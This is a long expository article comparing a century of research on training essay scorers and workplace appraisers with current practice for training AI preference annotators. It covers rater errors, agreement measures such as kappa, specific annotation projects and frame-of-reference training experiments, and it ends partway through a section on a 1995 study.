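# What research on training essay scorers and performance appraisers shows for AI preference annotation

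## What do essay scorers, appraising managers and AI preference annotators have in common?

Companies that build chatbots pay annotators to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The companies then train the chatbot on these choices, so it can pick up a bias that many annotators share, such as a preference for long answers. To guard against this, the companies, or the firms they hire, train the annotators and check their work before relying on it.

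Schools and employers faced the same difficulty much earlier. For about a century, psychologists have recorded the errors people make when they grade essays or appraise staff, and they have run controlled experiments to find out which of these errors training removes. How much of that research applies to judging chatbot answers depends on how similar the jobs are. In all three, a person works as a rater, someone who judges the quality of a piece of work.

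### Three rating jobs

An essay scorer reads many essays on the same topic and scores each against a rubric, which describes what every score requires. Anchor papers, sample essays that senior scorers have picked for each level, show what a 2 or a 4 looks like. In the writing section of TestDaF, an exam in German as a foreign language, two specialists score every essay independently, as Thomas Eckes of the TestDaF Institute explains in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). They give it one of four levels each for overall impression, treatment of the task and language.

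An appraising manager fills in a form about each member of staff, with separate ratings for things like reliability, initiative and quality of work. The ratings cover months of behaviour. The manager saw only part of it, remembers less, and has no text to reread.

A preference annotator reads a request to a chatbot and two or more answers, and says which answer is better. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an early eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only the preference label, which identifies the answer the annotator preferred in each pair.

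Developers then use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. It gives each answer a number, and its training pushes the number of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers used this method to train a model to summarise texts. People compared pairs of summaries, the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons, and they then trained the summarising model to write what the reward model scored highly. The reward model scores a great many answers that no annotator sees. It can learn any regular habit of the annotators, and Lambert lists a preference for wordiness and for certain formatting among the biases that developers have to watch for.

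### How the problem came to light

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the best-known early demonstration of halo in 1920, using ratings from the army. The handbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reproduces some of his correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. It is hard to believe that intelligence and physique were really so closely related. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated .67 on average with ability to fly, which is a very specialised skill. Thorndike's explanation, as Saal, Downey and Lahey report it in *Rating the Ratings* (1980), was that a rater thinks of a person as generally good or generally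 inferior, and that this impression influences the separate scores.

This argument has a gap, because some good qualities do go together, and the ratings alone cannot show how much of a .58 correlation came from the cadets' actual qualities and how much from the judge. A later critique, *Nature and consequences of halo error*, treated this as a flaw in the whole line of research. It proposed that applied researchers stop using halo measures as an outcome, because nobody had managed to separate true from illusory halo. That is a problem for any training programme that counts lower correlations between dimensions as a success.

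*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), is the landmark study for essays. It collected grades on 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability from 53 distinguished readers: English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was .31.

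The 94% figure exaggerates the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a few eccentric grades are enough to fill most of a nine-point scale. The correlation of .31 does not have that problem, and it is low. But Diederich and colleagues were studying "uncontrolled grading", so they made no attempt to give the readers a common standard. The study is therefore a baseline for training to improve on, not evidence against training. It does suggest that carelessness is not the main problem, because the readers were eminent people grading in their own way.

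More than half of the variation in grades came from chance or from individual readers' private tastes. The rest reflected substantial agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought", identified by factor analysis, which was used here to find groups of readers whose grades moved together. Profession explained little of this pattern, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. An earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), found a similar pattern with 20 readers and 38 essays, although its three groups were so weak that they might have been accidental.

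Diederich's five factors were ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour, and scholars of writing have argued about them since. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) recounts the charge, which Haswell had once made too, that the study set out to simplify and standardise something that ought to stay rich. Haswell later came to a kinder reading, that Diederich meant the rating scale that grew out of the study to give teachers a common vocabulary for settling their differences. The same dispute arises in preference annotation. If one annotator values clear organisation and another values a lively voice, training both to give the same label removes their disagreement without necessarily correcting an error.

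### Five ways in which raters go wrong

Severity is a tendency to score lower than other raters do, and leniency is the opposite. A severe essay scorer marks good and bad essays alike lower than colleagues would, giving a 3, for example, where they would give a 4. A severe annotator does the same when scoring chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and if most of those answers come from one chatbot, that chatbot will look worse than it is.

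Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found that most researchers measured a rater's severity by comparing the rater's average score with the midpoint of the scale. This method assumes that the average employee deserves a middling score, but employers select and train staff so that the average employee is better than that.

Centrality means using only the middle of the scale. An essay scorer gives 3 out of 5 to both a muddled essay and a brilliant one. An annotator keeps marking "tie" even when one of the two answers contains an invented quotation. A manager who gives everyone a 6 or a 7 out of 7 makes a slightly different error, which Saal and colleagues would call restriction of range. Those ratings cluster at the top of the scale instead of the middle, but they separate good staff from poor staff just as badly.

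The halo effect occurs when one impression of the work influences a rater's scores on separate qualities. An essay scorer might give a high mark for organisation because the vocabulary is impressive, even though the paragraphs could be in any order. Similarly, an annotator might give a chatbot answer a high mark for factual accuracy because it is confidently worded and neatly formatted, even though it gives the wrong date for a treaty.

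Inconsistency differs from the other rating errors because it has no pattern. A scorer might give the same essay a 2 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday, then lower the score of the next essay on a second reading. An annotator who sees the same pair of answers twice might pick a different winner the second time for no identifiable reason. Because these errors follow no rule, no correction can undo them.

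Drift is a change in how a rater judges over time while the instructions stay the same. For example, an essay scorer might require a clear thesis for a 4 in the first week but accept a vague one by the third. An annotator might start by marking down answers that open with praise for the user, then stop doing so after seeing several hundred of them. A whole team can drift together without noticing, because its members still agree with one another.

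### Agreement, self-consistency and accuracy

The most common check on raters is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give exactly the same score. Its weakness is that raters can agree by chance. Two annotators who toss a coin for every pair of answers will agree about half the time, and two scorers who give nearly every essay top marks will agree on nearly all of them, even if neither reads the essays.

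Kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement two raters reached with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each score. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. Weighted kappa also accounts for the distance between scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. With linear weights, a two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. Weighting makes no difference for a choice between two answers, because there are no distances to compare.

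Percent agreement and kappa can give quite different impressions of the same raters. In the OpenAI data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed, 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four qualities. For factual accuracy, two raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, yet quadratic weighted kappa was only .50. For the other three qualities, kappa ranged from .31 to .48. Most raters gave many 7s, particularly for accuracy and coherence, which makes exact matches more likely and lowers kappa. We can't tell from the agreement figures whether the summaries were mostly excellent or the raters could not distinguish the levels.

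Agreement with other raters is only one of three things worth knowing about a rater. The second is self-consistency, or how predictably the rater applies their own standard. The third is accuracy, or how close the rater's scores are to reference scores that experts or researchers have set, though these may themselves be unsound. An invented example with five essays shows how widely a rater's results on the three can differ.

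| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (reference: 4, 3, 5, 2, 4) | 3, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 4, 5, 3, 2, 4 |
| Average (reference: 3.6) | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Exact agreement with the reference | 0% | 60% |
| Correlation with the reference | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Pairs of essays in the right order | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

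Rater A scores every essay exactly one point too low, so anyone who knows this can add the point back and recover the reference scores. Rater B scores three of the five essays correctly and has the right average, so a supervisor who checked only averages would miss the problem. B's scores for the second and third essays are badly wrong in opposite directions, so no single adjustment can correct both. B may be erratic, or may be consistently applying a private standard, such as rewarding length. The supervisor can't tell which from five scores and would have to give B the same essays again to find out.

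The two raters have the same linear weighted kappa, but which of them is better depends on how the scores are used. If these were exam essays with a pass mark of 3, B would make every pass-or-fail decision correctly and A would fail a student who deserved to pass. Suppose instead that the five texts are chatbot answers to one request and a developer turns the scores into comparisons, as Lambert says some do. By the reference scores, one of the ten possible pairs is a tie and the other nine each have a better answer. A orders all nine correctly. B gets five of them wrong, which is worse than chance, and gives its highest score to an answer that ranks fourth out of five by the reference scores.

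Suppose a second rater gives the same scores as Rater A. The two agree 100% of the time, and both are wrong on every essay. The Council of Europe chapter calls this the agreement–accuracy paradox and uses real TestDaF raters to illustrate the problem. Across 14 pairs of raters, with 19 to 28 essays per pair, exact agreement ranged from 10% to 70%. Raters 13 and 03 agreed on only 24% of their essays, although their scores correlated at .66. Rater 03 gave the higher level in all 16 disagreements, so most of the apparent confusion was probably a difference in severity. Raters 13 and 16 agreed on 60% of essays, with a correlation of .84, but they may only have been equally severe. Their agreement cannot show whether either was accurate. Eckes's solution is the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that separates the quality of the work from the severity of the rater.

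### Where the jobs differ

Essay scorers and managers mostly give absolute scores, while preference annotators mostly compare answers. This difference matters for severity, because an annotator who thinks little of both answers must still pick one. A preference label also doesn't indicate whether the chosen answer was any good. Lambert points out that all the answers may be wrong, and the chosen one only less wrong than the rest.

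The jobs also differ in whether a correct judgment exists. For a mathematics problem it often does, so developers can build a preference pair automatically, with a correct solution as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. People are needed more for judging tone, clarity or helpfulness, where two sensible annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Essay scoring is in between. Nobody can prove that an essay is worth a 4, but a testing organisation can decide what a 4 should mean and hold its scorers to that. An AI company can do the same for its annotators if it knows what it wants them to prefer.

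Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that large testing organisations keep big pools of highly trained scorers, many of whom make a career of it, so a few unusual scorers do little harm. AI developers often recruit through crowdsourcing sites, or through firms that bring in subject experts for temporary projects. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, but the same chapter also says that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. In a small pool of new raters, two or three unusual ones can shift the labels noticeably. This is a reasonable inference from how the work is organised, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not test it by comparing the pools.

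Unlike essay scorers and annotators, managers have a stake in the result. They have to work with the people they rate, and a rating may decide a raise or a promotion. A manager can therefore know that an employee deserves a 3 and still give a 5. Essay scorers do not usually know the student, and annotators have no working relationship to protect. Both mostly want to finish the work and be asked back, which gives them a reason to produce whatever scores the checks reward.

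## How are preference annotators trained today, and has the training been tested?

The training programmes AI researchers have published mostly follow the same sequence. Annotators read guidelines, study worked examples and judge a pilot set that the researchers have already labelled. They discuss the disagreements, must reach a pass mark before starting the real work, and get feedback during it. OpenAI researchers published an early and unusually detailed version in 2020, in response to a problem in an earlier project.

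### How the sequence began

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four texts. When the texts were summaries, an annotator and a researcher picked the same one 38% of the time. Random picking would give 25%, and researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a language model on people's judgments.) The annotators liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the trained model copied heavily. The annotators thought the model's summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

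Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted a model that summarised Reddit posts well by their own standards, so they taught annotators to apply those standards. They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators, talked through the disagreements and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Later, 10–20% of each annotator's pairs came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they had differed. The researchers also ran a chat room and office hours, held occasional video calls about disagreements, and fired the weakest performers.

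On one subset of the data, annotators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Across all the training data, annotators' agreement with researchers was estimated at 73%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 38% from 2019, because the new annotators chose between two summaries and would agree with researchers 50% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, as in kappa, the old 38% becomes 0.17 and the new 73% becomes 0.46. Researchers' agreement with one another barely changed on this measure, from 0.47 to 0.46. So the task had probably not become much easier, and the annotators did agree with researchers more than before.

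This calculation is rough because picking the best of four is a slightly different task from choosing between two. Training was also only one of several changes. The 2020 team recruited more widely, dismissed people who did badly, and excluded pairs on which either side was indifferent from the agreement figures.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, put more effort into choosing people. They were building InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, and some of the requests it had to handle were sensitive. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to sensitive requests and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of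 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but did not apply these cutoffs strictly. They hired about 40 contractors and gave them onboarding, with detailed instructions for each task and a chat room for questions.

Those instructions changed during the project. Annotators were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An exam board could hardly change its standard halfway through marking, because students would get different scores for the same work. An AI developer can make such a change, but its annotators then have to unlearn part of what they practised.

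### The steps and their counterparts

Preference annotators work from written guidelines instead of an essay rubric. For comparing answers, these guidelines mostly set priorities rather than describe score levels. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and asked annotators to give more weight to those near the top. They gave no fixed rule for weighing one quality against another, and told annotators they would learn this through practice and feedback.

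In *PLLuM*, a project that built a family of Polish language models (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), annotators ranked four answers by correctness and helpfulness. They considered fluency, safety, fairness, coherence and length only when answers were otherwise close.

Worked examples correspond to the anchor papers used to train essay scorers. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used three worked examples for each of its 11 categories of risk: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline, each with the correct label and an explanation. The annotators were checking the test questions in a benchmark for AI tutors, not choosing between answers, and most of them had to decide whether a question really posed the risk assigned to it. The training has the same form as a preference programme, but the skill is closer to sorting items into categories.

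Worked examples may not teach preference annotators a standard as well as anchor papers teach essay scorers. A scorer can compare any new essay with an anchor paper, but a worked example shows only that one particular answer is better than another, so the annotator has to infer the general rule from the explanation.

Annotators then complete a pilot round, which resembles the practice stage of frame-of-reference training. This method from appraisal research teaches raters a shared standard through definitions, examples, practice ratings and feedback. Pilot rounds vary a lot in size. The PLLuM annotators rated and ranked 100 items with reference labels. Hazra and colleagues gave 30 items to students and 15 to workers from the recruitment site Prolific. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of how well AI models comment on fiction, annotators read a tutorial and then took a quiz on three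 stories that experts had annotated.

The results of a pilot round depend on the reference labels, which can be unreliable. In the summary project, two researchers working alone agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. A label that several researchers have discussed is therefore much more consistent than one researcher's first opinion, although discussion can also lead a group to agree on a mistake.

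After the pilot round, annotators review their disagreements in a calibration session, as testing organisations and employers call it. Each PLLuM annotator got an individual report, and group debriefings covered common errors, unclear guidelines and edge cases. Hazra and colleagues held a group discussion for the students in each stage. The Prolific workers, who never met, used a shared document in which a moderator replied to them. This allows less discussion than a meeting, but may be the only practical option for a scattered workforce.

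Requiring annotators to reach a pass mark is equivalent to the calibration test that essay scorers take, and 80% is a common mark. Hazra and colleagues required 80% agreement with the reference labels on the pilot items, plus 8 out of 10 on a separate qualification test. Of the 33 Prolific workers they recruited, 24 passed the qualification test, as did all three doctoral students and six of seven undergraduates. Because the test has only ten items, someone who is right 70% of the time would still pass it nearly 40% of the time. Kocoń and colleagues also required agreement with expert labels, but describe the required level only as the project's thresholds.

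*MENLO* (2025), which studied how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, also set a pass mark of 80% and retrained annotators who scored below it. Its practice tests covered tone, fluency and local factual knowledge, all with English examples. Passing shows that annotators understood the guidelines, but not that they can judge fluency in the language they were hired for.

Appraisal has no real equivalent to the pass mark. If a manager fails a rating test, the employer usually still needs that manager to appraise the team, because nobody else has seen the team's work, whereas an annotation team can hire someone else.

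The last step is feedback during production. In essay scoring, supervisors re-read a sample of each scorer's work. PLLuM's senior reviewers did the same, looking for extreme scores, too many ties, uneven use of the criteria and signs of fatigue. *Help Me Write a Story* calculated agreement and time per story after every batch, and graded the work of anyone who stood out. It threw out the work of annotators who failed these checks and had other people redo about 360 responses. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones to see whether annotators' preferences shifted over time, and found that they stayed roughly constant.

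Some steps have no obvious counterpart in essay scoring. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second annotator often commented on the first one's work, and the first could reply. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, because readers who already know the story tend to miss ambiguous sentences. Essay scorers don't have this problem because they have no original to compare the essay with.

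PLLuM also illustrates a problem that training would have to solve, which is that some annotators score more leniently than others. Besides ranking answers, annotators scored single answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The two answers to a request went to different annotators, and the answer with the higher average score became the preferred one. If one annotator is half a point more lenient than the other, that difference alone can decide which answer is preferred. The damage is probably small, because only 2,307 of the 57,374 preference pairs came from these scores. The rest came from rankings, where the same annotator saw all four answers.

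It is hard to know how closely the largest companies follow this sequence. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In the commercial contracts Lambert describes, calibration continues into production. The first weeks of deliveries serve partly to refine the task, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

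### What agreement after training can show

High agreement at the end of training does not show that the training worked, because the programme may have only removed the weaker annotators. Suppose ten people apply. Five agree with the researchers 80% of the time and five agree 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. The course teaches them nothing, but the final test removes the weaker five. Agreement among the rest is 80%, so the course appears to have added ten percentage points. To separate teaching from selection, researchers need a comparable group that skipped the course, and they need to count the people who failed.

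Most of these programmes lack an untrained comparison group. Hazra and colleagues report a multi-rater kappa of 0.82 for the undergraduates, who checked whether questions were scientifically sound, 0.74 for the doctoral students, who judged the risk categories, and 0.69 for the Prolific workers. They attribute the decline to increasingly subjective judgments and, in the last group, to a lack of expertise. That is plausible, but the groups differed in both task and background, and all of them had training. Kocoń and colleagues credit their recruitment and training with laying the foundation for high agreement, but give no figure beside that claim.

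Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators from the same companies, without a screening test, to find out whether people who had produced none of the training data would also prefer InstructGPT. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones. Nobody assigned people to the groups at random, so screening may not have caused the difference. Perhaps the screened annotators, chosen partly for their ability to spot sensitive content, noticed more to disagree about. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of training, and agreement within a group doesn't measure accuracy.

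Even if a training programme raises agreement, the reward model may not improve. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out labels from annotators who agreed less well with others, and the reward model did not get more accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the rest, but still better to include than to omit. This suggests that, above some level of quality, removing weaker labels helps about as much as losing the data hurts. Worse labels could still do harm, since the researchers had already fired their worst performers. They also improved labels without more training by taking the most common choice of three annotators, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They rarely did this, because they preferred to spend the money on labelling more pairs.

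### Comparing trained and untrained raters

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared trained and untrained people, which the programmes above do not do. They asked people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to read five short stories, local news articles or recipes and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. Untrained people were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than chance.

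Clark and colleagues then repeated the GPT-3 version with new participants, 130 for each combination of training method and type of text. The first method was a set of instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. In the second, people guessed whether each of three practice texts was written by a human or a machine, and saw the right answer and an explanation after each guess. The third paired each of the same practice texts with one from the opposite source that began from the same prompt, and asked people which one the machine wrote.

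| Training | Accuracy, all texts | Stories | News | Recipes | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Instructions | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Practice texts | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Practice pairs | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy overall, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Averaged across the three types of text (last column), people who had worked through the practice texts chose "definitely human" or "definitely machine" 65% of the time, up from 50%, but they were right only five percentage points more often. Agreement between raters stayed close to chance under every method, and accuracy was no higher where agreement was higher.

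The training did change what people paid attention to. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons participants gave for their judgments. Among untrained participants, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. Among those trained with practice texts, 33% concerned form and 50% concerned content. This shift may matter more for preference annotation than the accuracy scores do, because an annotator who judges by polish may miss an invented fact. That is an inference, since nobody in this experiment was choosing the better of two answers.

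Another weakness of the experiment is that Clark and colleagues took the untrained group from the first study instead of assigning people at random to training or no training. Both groups had the same texts, site and entry requirements, so a large difference between them is unlikely, but even a small one could matter because the effect being tested was also small. The training was also very short, with three practice texts compared with the 100 pilot items and group debriefings in PLLuM. Clark and colleagues suggest that longer training with qualified raters might work better. Their result is good evidence against relying on a few minutes of instruction, but we can learn little from it about a full programme.

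A later experiment, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), tested whether training leads people to follow a preference rule that researchers chose, but its participants judged movements on a simple grid rather than text.

Existing preference data cannot easily make up for the shortage of experiments. Released datasets typically contain the request, the answers and the label. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, they do not reliably identify the annotator, and they usually do not record what that person had seen before. Without that information, researchers cannot check whether annotators' labels improved after a calibration session, or whether those who barely passed the test did worse than the rest.

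## Which kind of training makes performance ratings more accurate?

Appraisal researchers have tested rater training in controlled experiments, which preference annotation mostly lacks. In a typical experiment, some people receive training and others don't, and then everyone rates the same videos of people at work. Experts have already scored the videos, so the researchers can measure accuracy as well as agreement, though some psychologists dispute whether expert scores should be called "true scores". Most of the raters are students, and their ratings don't affect anyone's raise. The experiments therefore test whether people can rate accurately, but not whether managers at work want to.

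### Teaching raters to avoid errors

Rater error training, the older approach, tells people about leniency, halo, centrality and similar faults and asks them to avoid these. Latham, Wexley and Pursell published the best-known version, a workshop for managers, in 1975. According to *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983), the managers watched a video of someone doing a job, rated that person, and saw everyone's ratings on a flip chart. They discussed why the ratings differed, then the trainer pointed out the errors and the group worked out how to avoid them. The workshop sharply reduced halo. It also reduced the effect of first impressions, favouritism towards people like oneself, and the contrast effect, which is rating someone lower because the previous person was excellent or higher because the previous one was poor.

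Simpler versions had mixed results. In 1975, Borman gave 90 managers a brief lecture advising them not to cluster their ratings of a person's separate qualities, and halo fell. Other researchers' lectures to students did not reduce halo, and neither did two-hour discussion groups.

Most of these researchers assumed, without checking, that fewer errors meant more accurate ratings. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, tested this by having students rate videos of people in two jobs. Training reduced halo, though unevenly across the two jobs, but did not improve accuracy. Accounts of a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence differ. According to Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, their error training reduced leniency and halo but lowered accuracy. Pulakos counts the same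 experiment among those that found no effect on accuracy.

The usual measures of rater error are almost unrelated to accuracy, so the problem with error training is not limited to a few programmes. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis, statistically combined the results of 10 studies with 1,096 participants. The average correlation between measures of error (halo, leniency and restriction of range) and measures of accuracy was .05. In an earlier estimate by Cooper, from only four studies, halo and accuracy shared a median of 8% of their variance, and raters with more halo tended to be slightly more accurate, which counts even more against error training.

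A rater can remove halo, as researchers usually measure it, without looking at the work, by giving different scores to different qualities. Taking a point off every score can remove leniency. Both changes improve the ratings on these measures, but the first makes them more accurate only if the people rated really are uneven across those qualities, and the second only if they really are worse than the rater thought.

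In Borman's videos, experts gave one manager between 1.50 and 2.79 on a seven-point scale for all five of the qualities that Pulakos later used, so a rater who gave five low scores would be right. They gave another manager 2.77 for controlling the interview and 5.93 for building rapport. Advice to spread the scores out makes ratings of the second manager more accurate but ratings of the first less accurate, and a rater can't tell from the advice which kind of manager they are rating.

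### Error training against accuracy training

Pulakos compared rater error training, the old approach, with a new one that Pulakos called rater accuracy training. Pulakos randomly assigned 108 undergraduates to four groups of 27. One group received error training, one received accuracy training, one received both and one received neither. They all rated six of Borman's videos, in which actors playing managers talked to a problem employee for five to nine minutes. The reference scores were the average ratings of 14 experts, who had studied the scripts beforehand and agreed closely with one another.

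The error training followed the 1975 workshop. In the accuracy training, the trainer explained that a job has several separate sides, went through the rating scales, and discussed what good, average and poor behaviour looked like on each. Trainees then rated two practice videos, discussed their ratings and learned how accurate they were. Both programmes lasted 90 minutes, used the same practice videos and scales, and included practice and discussion. The main difference was what people discussed, which makes this a much better comparison than most.

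| Training | Average distance from reference scores | Correlation with reference scores | Excess correlation between qualities | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | .68 | .50 | 0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | .77 | .05 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | .84 | .40 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | .77 | .11 | −0.03 |

The distances and leniency are in points on the seven-point scale. Pulakos averaged the correlations with the reference scores on a transformed scale, and the table shows these averages converted back to ordinary correlations. The fourth column measures halo, which is how much more a rater's scores for different qualities moved together than the experts' scores did. The halo values are still on the transformed scale.

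Accuracy training alone produced the most accurate ratings on both measures. The average rating was about 0.4 points closer to the reference scores than it was without training. Accuracy training also removed leniency, which error training warned raters about but did not change.

Error training almost eliminated the excess correlation between qualities, but the ratings were not significantly closer to the reference scores than those of the untrained group. This suggests that halo was not the main problem with the ratings, probably because a rater can vary scores across qualities by the right amount overall and still give the uneven scores to the wrong people. Accuracy training barely changed the excess correlation, and it made halo slightly worse on Pulakos's other measure, which looked at the spread of each manager's scores. A researcher who checked only for halo would therefore have chosen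 error training, even though accuracy training produced more accurate ratings.

The scores of people given error training did correlate better with the reference scores than the untrained group's, and the difference was statistically significant. Pulakos concluded that error training may help raters put people in roughly the right order on each quality, but may not help them give each person the right score. This matters for preference annotation, where often only the order counts. But accuracy training improved the correlation more.

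The group that received both kinds of training did significantly worse than the accuracy-training group on correlation. It also did slightly worse on distance, but that gap could be chance. Pulakos suggested that trainees may have had too much to take in, because the combined programme had to fit into the same 90 minutes, or that the warnings may have drawn their attention away from the managers and towards their own scores. Several students in this group said they had deliberately spread out their ratings to avoid the errors, although they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly. Their reports support the second explanation, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

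A later experiment suggests that combining the methods isn't always harmful. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, gave one group a programme that included error training, frame-of-reference training and two other kinds. That group's ratings of how well an employee did the assigned tasks came closest to the experts' ratings. But the student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, and students joined sessions based on when they were free, so the groups may have differed from the start. The groups that studied rating errors also scored higher on a quiz about biases, though the quiz didn't measure how accurately they rated.

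### How frame-of-reference training works

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative to error training. Their trainees began with job descriptions and worked out what each job required. They then rated a fictitious employee, justified their ratings, and debated the differences between their ratings and the correct ones supplied by the trainer.

Pulakos's accuracy training is an early relative of this method, and later researchers have often copied its steps. A short session takes about 45 minutes:

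1. The trainer explains that raters will judge several separate qualities. Trainees follow on their own copies of the scales while the trainer reads out the definition of each quality and the descriptions of the score levels.
2. The trainer describes behaviour that would earn a high, middling or low score on each quality.
3. Trainees watch a practice video of someone who does well on some qualities and badly on others, and they rate it.
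4. The trainer writes their ratings on a whiteboard, and the group discusses them.
5. The trainer gives the target score for each quality and explains which behaviour justifies it.

The mixed performance in step 3 is useful because trainees can't score it correctly from a general impression. If the person in the video were good at everything, a trainee who simply liked them could give five high scores and get them all right.

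Like the error workshop, frame-of-reference training had videos, practice ratings and a flip chart, but the trainer handles disagreements differently. When one trainee gives a 6 for rapport and another gives a 3, an error trainer might ask whether the first is being too lenient. A frame-of-reference trainer asks what the manager did and which score that behaviour deserves, so the trainee learns a standard that also applies to the next manager.

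Accuracy training may work better when the standard it teaches is clear. In Pulakos's experiment, it improved ratings on three of the five qualities: controlling the interview, resolving conflict and developing the employee. For developing the employee, the description of a 7 included setting specific days and times to discuss the employee's progress. For building rapport, where training had no effect, a 7 involved discussing the employee's problems in a "warm and supportive manner". Two people can easily disagree about whether the same conversation was warm. Pulakos suggested that the clarity of the standards explained the difference only after seeing the results, so this is a guess, though a plausible one.

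People can also absorb only so much at once. Pulakos planned to use seven qualities but found in trial sessions that trainees could not learn them all in 90 minutes. Pulakos dropped two whose levels trainees found hard to tell apart, which makes the training look somewhat better than it would have if such difficult qualities had been kept.

Training also seems to work best when it matches the judgment raters will make. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, divided 144 students among three kinds of session and two kinds of rating form. One form asked how good a manager's behaviour was, and the other asked how many times the manager had done certain things. The session designed for the first form taught students to evaluate behaviour, much as the earlier accuracy training did. In the session for the second form, students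 memorised a list of important behaviours and practised keeping a mental count. A third group did a role-play exercise of the same length instead.

On the evaluation form, training in evaluation, which taught raters a shared standard, gave the most accurate ratings, followed by training in counting and then the role play. On the counting form, where raters reported how often something happened, only training in counting helped. This gives some reason to doubt that training annotators to score single answers would fully prepare them to choose between two, though Pulakos did not test comparisons.

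### Explanation, practice or feedback?

Frame-of-reference training combines several components, and experiments give conflicting results about which of them improves accuracy. *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy of Behavioural Observation and Performance Ratings* (Cesare and Dickinson, 1995) varied the training method and the amount of practice separately. Its 99 students received frame-of-reference training, a method in which an expert thinks aloud while rating, or only basic instructions. Within each method, students rated zero, one or three practice videos. The next day they rated seven interviews.

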